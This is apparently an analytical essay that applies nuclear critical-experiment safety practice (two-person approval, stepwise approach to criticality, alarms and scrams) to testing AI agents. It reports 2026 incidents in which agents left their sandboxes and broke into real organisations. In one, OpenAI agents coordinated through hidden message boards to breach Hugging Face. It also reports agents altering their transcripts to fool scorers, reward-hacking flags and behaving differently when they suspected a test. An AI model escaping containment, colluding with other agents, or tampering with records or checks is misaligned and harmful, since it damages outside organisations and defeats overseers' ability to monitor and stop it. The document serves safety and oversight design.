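| Opening network access | A member of the security team | What the agent could reach, and why a simulated copy would not do | At a fixed hour, when the connection closes automatically |
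| Removing safeguards | Someone responsible for the model's safety, outside the evaluation team | Which protections will be off, and what network access the agent will have meanwhile | When the set ends and the filters switch back on |

The same people should review both the decision to turn off a developer's filters and the decision to give the model internet access. In AISI's July tests, the filters were off and internet access was on, and each was standard practice. Someone who approved the two requests on different days, or saw only one of them, could easily miss that together they gave a model with fewer protections access to real targets.

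The second approver should not share the evaluation team's deadline, and either person should be able to refuse without persuading the other. One named person should still be in charge of the test, as the nuclear standard requires. The 1963 accident suggests that the second approval should not come from the most senior person. A middle-ranking engineer who can refuse without their manager holding it against them is probably a better choice than a director who signs twenty approvals a day.

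The two-person rule looks useful for two of the three 2026 incidents considered here, and only if the second person does some independent work. In the Claude intrusions, a second approver who only read the prompt would have made the same mistake as the first, but one who tested the connection would not have. At AISI, a colleague used to open internet access would probably have approved it, but someone from outside might have asked why it was still the default for much stronger models. A second approval would have done little about the unknown flaw behind the Hugging Face attack.

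Approval can also become a habit, as minor operations did at RA-2. Developers have an advantage here because they can test their approvers easily and safely. They could slip known faults into plans, such as a company name that belongs to a live website, and count how many each approver misses and how many both miss. If there are 500 planted faults and each person misses 50, both should miss about five of the same faults if their misses are independent. If 30% of each person's misses have a shared cause, both should miss about 17. With only a few dozen planted faults, the difference would be too small to detect. The exercise also gives approvers a reason to keep looking, since some of the plans they review really are wrong.

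### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Colleagues at one company share training, managers and a release date, so adding an outsider is an obvious way to reduce shared errors. Until recently, outsiders tended to know too little, because they had only a few days of limited access to the model, which is not enough to understand how a developer has set up its own tests.

Two arrangements from autumn 2026 address this. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,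 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This lets an assessor know much more. Someone with an employee's access can compare a plan with the running system, which an outsider with only a connection to the model cannot do. Anthropic's terms look somewhat stronger on publication because they allow only narrow redactions, while an assessor may find it hard to refuse a request for a delay. Much also depends on the "agreed scope" in OpenAI's arrangement. If it excludes the test environments, the assessor has no more chance of finding an open connection than the engineers in the RA-2 control room had of noticing the water in the tank.

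Their independence is harder to judge. Embedding eases the problems of short testing windows and limited access, but Lawrence Chan told Axios that these were "downstream" of voluntary access, and a company that has invited an evaluator in can presumably decline to renew the invitation. Axios also describes a case in which an outside firm has to choose between acting on its concerns and keeping a customer. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on the exploit market. When he raised the problem, one AI company replied that its model could use the open internet to find new ones.

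METR's presence at both companies lets its staff carry lessons from one to the other. But if METR overlooks a kind of fault at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. OpenAI's use of four organisations should reduce this risk if they examine the same things by different methods, but not if each examines a separate subject.

These evaluators most clearly lack the crew member's power to halt the work. The rights the companies have described are to see and to publish. Publishing can embarrass a company into better practice, but it comes too late for the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. A developer could go further and give an embedded evaluator one of the two approvals needed to open the network or remove safeguards. This would slow some tests, and an evaluator who had approved a test would struggle to investigate it impartially if it went wrong. With evaluators from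 several organisations embedded, one organisation could approve tests and another investigate them. I expect developers would resist giving an outsider a veto over their schedule, but the veto would be worth having largely because it could stop tests they wanted to run.

### Whether an AI reviewer counts

Developers will want to give the second approval to an AI model, because it can read every line of every plan at any hour and would have no other engagement to get to. For checks such as comparing the prompt with the measured network settings, it may well miss fewer errors than a tired engineer.

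A reviewer built on the same model as the agent, or on the model that helped write the test environment, is likely to find the same things plausible and so miss the same faults. If each checker misses 10% of faults and 70% of those misses have a shared cause, both miss about 7.1%, so the second review adds little. The overlap also depends on context. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better without the run's earlier history, so a fresh copy with less context can be a partly independent check on the original. A model from another developer would probably be more independent, although large models learn from much the same text. The planted faults would measure the overlap for AI reviewers as well as for people, and testing the AI reviewers would be far cheaper.

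An AI reviewer also sees only what somebody gives it. If all it gets is a plan that says there is no internet access, it is in the same position as the eight authors who had the wrong diameter. It needs to be able to test the connection itself, and the team that wants to launch should not control what it reads.

The nuclear standard suggests a suitable role for an AI reviewer. Each of an assembly's radiation detectors must be able to trigger a shutdown by itself, independently of the control system, but the detectors play no part in deciding whether the experiment should start. Developers could similarly let an AI reviewer block any launch, while still requiring approval from two people. A mistaken refusal delays the team by a few hours, whereas a mistaken approval may harm a company that has never heard of the test.

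## Raising the hazard in steps

Two people who approve a launch still have to decide how large the first one should be. Critical-experiment laboratories start far below criticality and approach it in small steps, using a measurement after each step to decide the size of the next. This works because they can measure how close a subcritical assembly is to criticality while it is still safe.

### Counting neutrons

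Experimenters put a neutron source in the assembly and count the neutrons that reach a detector. Each source neutron starts a chain that dies out, but the chains get longer as k approaches 1. On average, one source neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in all. This sum is the multiplication, M:

M = 1/(1 − k), so 1/M = 1 − k

As k approaches 1, M grows without limit and 1/M falls to zero. Experimenters therefore plot 1/M against the amount of material and extend the line to zero to predict where the assembly will go critical. They seldom know the exact strength of the source, so they estimate 1/M by dividing the initial count rate by the current one, according to the US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993).

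In the invented example below, a team adds identical units of fissile material. It draws a straight line through the last two data points to estimate how many more units would make the material critical, and it never adds more than half that number at once.

| Units in place | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical number | Most the team may add next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | none yet | 4, from a cautious calculation |
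| 4 | 200 | 0.50 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 300 | 0.33 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 500 | 0.20 | 11 | 1 |
| 9 | 750 | 0.13 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.07 | 11 | 0 |

The ninth unit adds 250 counts per second and the tenth adds 750, although the units are identical. In a similar example from *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of the same handbook, halving the distance below criticality doubles the count rate from 42 to 83 per second.

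The first prediction in the example was too low, which is the safe direction. *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos paper from 2000, warns that the plot is usually a curve and that the prediction can also be too high, partly because equal units do not contribute equally to the multiplication. Suppose the count after four units had been only 125. The line would then have predicted a critical number of 20, and the team's rule would have allowed eight more units, for a total of 12. If the true critical number was still 11, that single step would have caused an excursion. The early steps therefore have to be small even when the line predicts that criticality is far off.

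### Skipped steps

Before the first measurement, operators have no data to extrapolate from. Chelyabinsk-70 had a rule for this situation, which McLaughlin and colleagues quote: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." The two specialists in the fatal 1968 accident broke this rule. Under it, operators cannot relax precautions because of a calculation or a resemblance to an earlier assembly. Applied strictly, the rule also covers any assembly that has changed since its last measurement.

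In April 1952, staff at Los Alamos were stacking uranium plates in an assembly called Jemima, which a machine closed by remote control. They closed it twice, the second time with one more plate, then added another plate and closed it again. The assembly went critical, and the automatic scram separated the two halves. Nobody received any radiation. Two people had independently made the same error in a calculation. The operating rules also required a graph, but the staff had not plotted the measurements they already had. McLaughlin and colleagues report that a plot of 1/M against the number of plates clearly shows that the last plate was too many. The graph would have been a more independent check than the second calculation because it uses counts from the assembly itself.

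In February 1971, a supervisor at the Kurchatov Institute pumped water into a tank of fuel rods, relying on a result from a different core. The experiment compared iron and beryllium as reflectors. In the first core, replacing iron with beryllium had raised the reactivity by only 0.8%. Staff had done calculations for the second core only with an iron reflector, but they assembled it with the beryllium still in place. The supervisor assumed that the difference would again be small, but it was about 10%. The outermost rods of the second core contained no added neutron absorber, which may explain why the reflector mattered so much more.

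The neutron source was not in the core, so nobody could have plotted 1/M as the water rose. The core produced about 50 bursts. Each burst boiled and splashed water out of the tank, and the pump refilled it. This went on for five to seven minutes, until the electricity went off at the substation. The laboratory's requirements treated adding water as an experiment that needed a full crew. Staff should have added the water in steps, plotting 1/M and extending the line after each one.

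People can defeat the pauses that a laboratory builds into its equipment. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, the pump that raised the water level in the ZEEP reactor stopped unless somebody pressed a button about every ten seconds. A technician had orders to stop pumping well below the critical level. When a physicist on top of the reactor asked for a tool, the technician wedged the button with a chip of wood and took the tool up. The reactor went critical and shut itself down, but all three people on top exceeded their quarterly dose limit.

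### Steps that gave false reassurance

Some teams proceeded in steps and still had an accident. In the 1951 Hanford excursion, operators withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps but did not wait long enough between them. The count rate takes longer to settle near criticality, so a reading taken too soon can make the assembly look safer than it is.

At Vinca in 1958, the experimenters raised the heavy water around their uranium rods in steps, aiming for a high but subcritical multiplication. After the last step, one detector behaved erratically, and the team disconnected it. Two others levelled off at a higher reading, as they had after earlier steps, but this time they had reached the highest value they could show, and the power was still rising. Five to eight minutes later, someone smelled ozone and realised the reactor was supercritical. One of the six people there died, and the other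 five had severe radiation sickness.

In 1963 the Livermore team took seven good measurements as it raised a uranium core into a set of uranium rings. After the eighth step, which also looked normal, the assembly suddenly went far past critical. The core was probably slightly off centre and had lifted one or more rings, which then settled into place. The measurements had been accurate, but they were of a looser arrangement than the team thought it had.

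In the 1962 SPERT test in Idaho, even the prediction was good. Researchers were giving a small water-cooled core increasingly violent bursts of power to learn when the bursts become destructive. They described each burst by its period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. Bursts with periods above 8 milliseconds had only slightly distorted the fuel plates. Two bursts at 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds caused some distortion and a little melting, which fitted the trend, and nothing suggested the trend would break.

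The researchers then tried 3.2 milliseconds. The burst closely matched the prediction, although all 270 plates melted to some degree. About 15 milliseconds after it ended, a steam explosion destroyed the core, apparently because the molten fuel heated the water very quickly. The researchers knew that the BORAX-I reactor had exploded at 2.6 milliseconds, but they had not expected a violent result at 3.2. They had extrapolated the nuclear behaviour correctly, but the damage came from a different process that began only once enough fuel had melted. Nobody received a significant dose.

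### What testers can raise in steps

Testers of an AI agent can raise at least five things separately.

| What testers raise | A low first setting | What a good result there may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model | An older model in the same environment | A stronger model may behave differently |
| Tools | Only those the task needs | A new tool may open a route out |
| Network access | None | An agent may treat real services and people differently from simulated ones |
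| Length of the run | A few hundred actions | Trouble may start later |
| Number of agents running together | One | Some actions are possible only through cooperation |

A short trial can be misleading, and there is no obvious length at which testers can stop watching for trouble. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the agent attacked only its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A trial limited to 1,500 actions would have shown no problem. In contrast, by action 67 Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing its malicious package.

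No known quantity can be used for an agent the way 1/M is used for a critical assembly. Plates, water and reflectors all change k, so one measurement covers them all. The five settings in the table have no common measure, and existing measures of misconduct do not follow a smooth trend. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the share of runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox fell from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48% for Opus 4.7 and 35% for Opus 4.8. Extending that trend would have given a rate below 35% for Mythos 5, but it made an attempt in 59% of runs.

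Different measures also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, the best result of the eight models. But in the simulated hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, the third-worst result. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, all eight models scored zero, including Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems. Like the steady detector readings at Vinca, those zeros are weak evidence of safety. Anthropic doubts that these tests rank its models precisely, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works.

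Even without a 1/M, testers can follow the rule for unmeasured systems by treating any untried combination of settings as unsafe. They cannot try every combination, since five settings with three levels each give 243. They can instead change one setting at a time toward the combination they need, and finish by testing that exact combination. This last test matters because in the Kurchatov accident, a change that made little difference in one arrangement made a large difference in another.

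Anthropic's August guidance for outside testers includes some steps of this kind. Anthropic asks testers to start with no internet access and to confirm that the task is solvable. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should supervise the attempt closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Ideally, testers do this at length before the main runs, because an evaluation may run thousands of times. The escape attempt is the part of the guidance most like a critical experiment, because testers deliberately approach the failure they fear. If the model fails to escape, however, they learn only that it did not find a way out or did not reveal one.

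After an unexpected result, evaluators should return to an earlier step. CSIS recounts that OpenAI discovered its agents' unauthorised cooperation weeks before the Hugging Face attack, after the cooperation caused an outage. The company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their means of communication. Going back to single agents with no shared storage would have been slower, but it would have shown whether the patch worked before the company exposed it to thousands of agents.

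Raising the hazard in steps takes time that testers may not have. Irregular has at most 72 hours, and a trial as long as the longest Claude intrusion would take 34 of them. To save time, testers may let software start each larger batch automatically unless somebody objects, which has the same effect as the chip of wood at Chalk River. It would be safer for the software to stop after each batch until someone has read the transcripts.

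### When the model suspects a test

Unlike neutrons, an agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives models' growing ability "to detect and manipulate testing" as a reason the company cannot guarantee future safety. There is already some evidence that a model's behavior depends on who it thinks will see it. When investigators questioned Mythos 5 about its intrusion, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

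In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, suspecting a test seems to have made models behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that it will make them behave better than they would in real use. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. It did not state in any of these runs that both were real. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

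These results do not show how the models would treat a target they believed to be real. The results may overstate the danger, since a model has less reason to hold back when it appears that nobody can be hurt. But Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real systems, so a model's stated belief that its target is simulated offers outsiders little protection.

Trends between models are also hard to interpret when models suspect that the setting is fake. Anthropic found that the two newer models decided the setting was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and did severe harm less often even when they had decided so. Both differences lower the measured rate of severe harm, but only the second clearly means that the newer models are more careful. If a later model is better at recognising simulations, its rate could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how it would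 act on a real network. Testers should therefore record how often a model voices suspicion at each step, and be wary of extending a trend when that frequency changes. This record will be incomplete, because models do not write down everything that influences them.

### Timetables and safety margins

Developers' published frameworks mostly base their steps on the model's capabilities and the calendar. Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment resembled the rule of stopping short of the critical point.

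Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the version in force since July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so nobody can calculate in advance how far below the threshold a model is.

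Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise begins by identifying capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. An early-warning evaluation has an alert threshold, which should be low enough that a model cannot pass from there to the critical level before the next round of tests:

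safety margin ≥ rate of improvement × time between tests

The margin is only as reliable as the estimate of how fast models are improving. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. If the doubling time is four months, that length grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A developer whose models start improving faster has to test more often or lower the alert threshold. CSIS recommends reassessing a model after any material change in its performance, which is a better trigger than a fixed date because it does not depend on a forecast.

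These timetables determine when a developer tests or reports on a model. The developer decides separately how quickly to enlarge a test already under way, and the number of runs matters most in that decision.

### From one run to 100,000

Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review by Anthropic broke into real organisations. If each run independently had this chance p of doing so, the chance of at least one such run among n would be

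P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 6/141,006

The chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 4% for 1,000 runs, 35% for 10,000 and 99% for 100,000. The same agent doing the same task can therefore be unlikely to cause harm in a trial but almost certain to cause some at full scale.

A clean trial gives little assurance about a larger launch. If n independent runs pass without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a clean result would occur about 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could be 3 in 1,000, and a launch of 10,000 runs would then produce about 30 harmful ones. Incident counts are a poor substitute for neutron counts because they stay at zero until somebody is harmed. Testers would get earlier warning by counting blocked attempts to leave a sealed sandbox, which should be more common and hurt nobody.

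The six runs were not independent, because all came from one company's faulty environments and four repeated the same exercise. Suppose the faulty environments accounted for 1% of all runs, a figure invented for illustration. The rate inside them would then be about 0.43%, and the rate elsewhere would be zero. If a developer did 100,000 runs in one environment chosen at random, the chance of any harm would be about 1% instead of 99%. But if that environment was faulty, about 430 runs would cause harm. The simple formula would greatly overstate the chance of an incident and understate its size.

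The rate also depends on which runs go into the total. Including the January intrusion, Anthropic counted seven runs that had broken into real systems among the 481 million transcripts it eventually searched, many of which were unrelated to hacking. That is about one in 69 million. Neither that figure nor one in 23,500 predicts what will happen in a particular test.

Decisions within a single run may be linked too. In reruns from the point where the internal research model had stopped its attack, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If instead it tends to repeat its earlier choice, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, so testers cannot assume that a longer run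 gives an agent more chances to reconsider.

One run can also make another more dangerous. During the Opus 4.7 intrusion, the agent found accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. OpenAI's agents, launched in the tens of thousands, passed information to one another. If each harmful run leads on average to r further harmful runs, one initial case produces

1/(1 − r)

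cases in all, which is the formula for neutron multiplication with r in place of k. An r of 0.5 doubles the number of cases and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the formula no longer gives a limit. Nobody has measured r for agents, and it could jump as soon as one of them posts working instructions for the rest. But testers can hold it near zero by giving each run its own storage and accounts and leaving no route between runs. Connecting the agents to one another should therefore be among the last steps, beginning with two.

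## Watching the run and stopping it

Testers do not always choose when agents start working together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security monitoring had raised an alert about an earlier round of the same evaluation, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Staff at nuclear laboratories also missed or misread warnings, and in some of their accidents the emergency stop caused the damage.

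### Instruments that were wrong or switched off

At Vinca in 1958, the two detectors that the six experimenters still trusted had both reached the top of their range. They agreed only because they had the same limit, but the agreement must have looked like confirmation. Someone finally smelled ozone, which forms when intense radiation acts on the oxygen in air.

The reactor had two safety rods of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, but nobody had connected them to the power recorder, so they could not drop automatically. An automatic trip set somewhat below the detectors' maximum would have released the rods while the readings were still accurate. The six people received between 205 and 433 rem before somebody used the rods to stop the reaction.

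At Los Alamos in December 1949, an operator was testing two new control rods for the water boiler, a small reactor fuelled with uranium solution. The operator first lifted each rod by hand and timed its fall, which was safe because either rod alone kept the reactor subcritical. The operator then lifted both at once, held them for about five seconds, dropped them, and soon repeated this. With both rods out, the reactor went slightly past prompt critical. Nobody noticed straight away because every instrument was off except a thermometer, which showed a rise of 25°C. The operator received a dose of only 2.5 rad.

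The operator presumably saw this as a mechanical test that needed no neutron counters. The men at Sarov in 1963 and the pair at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 also had important detectors switched off. In each case, people could mistake a detector that was off for one that was detecting nothing unusual. McLaughlin and colleagues advise caution with any safety hardware that can fail without its users noticing. Many industrial sensors address this problem by sending a small current to indicate zero, so that no current at all means a broken wire. Similarly, the detectors at Vinca needed to display "out of range" when radiation exceeded their scale, instead of repeating their highest reading.

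### Safeguards that staff defeated

The technician who wedged the pump button at ZEEP disabled one safeguard, but the reactor's scram still tripped at about 3 watts. The scram circuit also contained an interlock, a device that prevents an operation until a safety condition is met, which cut off the pump despite the chip of wood. The power may still have doubled several times beyond the trip level. Enough radiation scattered out of the reactor's unshielded top to shut down the NRX reactor in the next building.

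On 28 May 1965, staff at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico had just replaced the steel bolts in a pulsed reactor with uranium alloy ones and were remeasuring how much each moving part affected the reactivity. To get a better measurement for one part, the safety block, they wanted more neutrons than their source supplied. They bypassed an interlock and drove the block inwards, towards what they thought was a known state.

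The reactor went past prompt critical before the block was in place. Every scram worked, but too late to stop the burst, which lasted 28 millionths of a second. Godiva, an assembly of similar design, took about 40 thousandths of a second to scram, more than a thousand times as long. The burst ended because the hot metal expanded. The heads snapped off the new bolts, and parts of the reactor flew up to 15 feet. Nobody received a measurable dose.

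A backup has to act faster than the failure it guards against. At ZEEP the water rose slowly, so the scram had time to work even though the technician had defeated the pump timer. At White Sands the burst was too fast for the scram, and the interlock the staff had bypassed was probably the only safeguard that could have prevented it.

### When the stop is the dangerous step

On 1 February 1951, staff at Los Alamos were measuring how close together two pieces of enriched uranium could safely be under water. They finished at a multiplication of 65.5, which corresponds to a k of about 0.985, and scrammed the assembly. The scram started draining the water, dropped a cadmium screen, and quickly lifted one piece with an air-driven cylinder. That piece had been hanging slightly lower than the other, so lifting it brought the two level and made the assembly more reactive. The water rushing past also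 swung the pieces closer together. The assembly went past prompt critical and produced about 10¹⁷ fissions, about 30 times as many as in the accident that killed Slotin. The staff were operating the equipment remotely and received no dose.

The lift dated from 1949, when the apparatus held a single piece of uranium, which could only become less reactive as it left the water. Staff later added a support for a second piece, and apparently nobody rechecked what the lift would do.

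Three months after the February 1971 accident at the Kurchatov Institute, another team there was measuring how many fuel rods it took to reach criticality at different spacings. During the experiment, the team took the precautions its colleagues had skipped in February, adding rods a few at a time and plotting 1/M after each step. After the last measurement, on 26 May, the supervisor had all the control and emergency rods inserted and the neutron source removed, and four people went in to look at the assembly.

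The supervisor then ordered the tank drained through the emergency valve, which emptied it in 20 to 30 seconds. After earlier experiments, staff had used a slow valve that took 15 to 20 minutes. The rods stood on a plastic plate nearly as wide as the tank, so the water above it could not drain past quickly enough. The plate sagged under the load, and the rods slipped out of their upper support and fanned apart. They had been packed so tightly that criticality took about seven times as many rods as it would at the best spacing. As the rods spread, they came close to that spacing, and the assembly went far past critical.

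A technician beside the tank received about 6,000 rem and died after five days. The supervisor received 2,000 rem and died after 15 days. The other two received 700 to 800 rem and survived with lasting ill health. McLaughlin and colleagues mainly blame the flimsy construction, built without any calculations, and also the haste at the end. A trial with dummy rods would probably have shown the plate sagging.

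Other shutdowns failed less dramatically. At Oak Ridge in February 1956, a falling cadmium sheet seems to have made waves in a shallow tank of uranium solution, and the waves briefly gathered the solution into a more reactive shape. When a scram was called for at EBR-1, an experimental reactor in Idaho, in November 1955, someone started the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of the fast shutdown. The mistake delayed the shutdown by at most two seconds, and nearly half the core melted. In the February 1971 accident at the Kurchatov Institute, the facility manager tried to reach the control console to drain the tank, but steam and radiation kept him away. The people who could stop the pump were at the electricity substation.

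### What an alarm can prevent

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that alarms and prompt evacuation saved lives in the plant accidents, although an alarm cannot undo the first burst. Most of those accidents continued after that burst. At Tokaimura, it produced only about 2% of all the fissions. The figure for a 1958 accident at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant is below 1%, and McLaughlin and colleagues say that either the reaction started slowly, without a true burst, or the estimate is wrong. In experiments with similar solutions, further bursts followed at intervals of 10 to 20 seconds, so a worker who left at once could avoid much of the dose.

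In the Mayak accident of January 1958, nearly all the fissions came in one burst, so no alarm could have saved the three people holding the tank. After workers evacuate, they have to stay out. One died after going back without approval or a proper understanding of the hazard, and another unapproved return led to serious exposures. In two accidents, instruments that could be read from outside helped staff follow the rise and fall of the reaction and go in to end it by hand when they expected the radiation to be lowest.

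A break-in by AI agents usually develops over hours or days, so an alarm raised after it starts can still prevent most of the harm, but only if somebody acts on it.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitoring problem began in training, before the evaluation that led to the attack. According to the company's technical report, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a training task on 8 May 2026 that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get them through the server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May.

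Training also seems to have strengthened the habit. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. Some had received a reward after finding an unintended way to complete a task.

The events of June and July happened in the ExploitGym evaluation. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack, which it proves by retrieving a flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted the correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

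Nobody had meant to set impossible tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator control of the package server | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
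| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and let evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started new message boards | No reported response |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Were still trying to get further into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
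| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

After the restart on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR, investigating with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already public. On 11 July, after one agent showed it could read files on a Hugging Face server, more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator control of several groups of machines in less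 than 13 hours.

Many agents already had the correct flag through a shortcut, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this check worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody at OpenAI decided to end the attack. METR does not know why the agents stopped, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face blocked the remaining agents.

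Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company accepts that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. Three groups of its staff had each seen part of the problem. One team saw the messages in May, responders on 27 June connected the message board with an evaluation, and responders on 5 July found that agents had taken over the server. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the server, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents built another one the day after testing resumed.

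OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. A plausible one is that the responders had an innocent explanation, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The team at Vinca similarly had an ordinary explanation for a reading that levelled off. A useful alarm for an evaluation distinguishes an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else.

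### A record the agent cannot change

Testers normally learn what an agent did from its transcript. But METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained passages the agents had altered. The alterations it found were small, obvious tests meant to fool an automated scorer rather than a human reader. METR could not rule out subtler alterations.

OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the records that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different attempts or different copies of the records, but the disagreement matters because METR read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Until somebody resolves it, testers should treat a transcript as the agent's own statement and check it against another source.

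Both alerts that identified the evaluation, on 27 June and 19 July, came from a security tool that monitored network activity and requests involving credentials. The team at Vinca lacked this kind of independent measurement. However, the passwords and keys that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the tool's own sensors, so the tool was not entirely out of their reach. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. Testers can reduce this risk by copying network records, as they are created, to a separate system whose credentials are not stored anywhere in the test environment.

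Another source of evidence is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that AI monitors were already reading this reasoning in many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. METR found that agents that wanted to alter their recorded actions did not try to disguise their reasoning and often stated the plan openly. Monitors would therefore have had plenty of evidence to find in these evaluations.

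Depending on that to continue would be risky. METR does not know why the agents assumed that nobody would check their reasoning, and a later model might not assume it. The monitor can also be biased in the agents' favor. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may be no more independent than the second saturated detector.

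Testers who switch off the filters for a hacking test can still keep the monitoring, because a monitor that only checks for activity outside the permitted targets does not lower the score. They could also keep a tool like OpenAI's "auto-review". Before the tested model takes an action that needs special permission, another model checks it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

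Testers also need to be able to tell when a monitor has failed. They can check by triggering a harmless event that it should flag, such as an attempt to contact a forbidden address that the testers own. If no flag arrives within a few minutes, the software should treat the monitor as broken and pause the test. With one such check every hour, a silent failure would go unnoticed for about half an hour on average. OpenAI is adding automatic checks of this general kind, along with decoys meant to attract and reveal intruders.

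### From the alert to the stop

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks while it extended its monitoring.

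OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because during the investigation the company tuned its monitoring to recognise the behaviour in this incident. Still, detecting at least one agent in a large group should not be difficult. If a monitor catches only 30% of the agents involved, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of the first ten is

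1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

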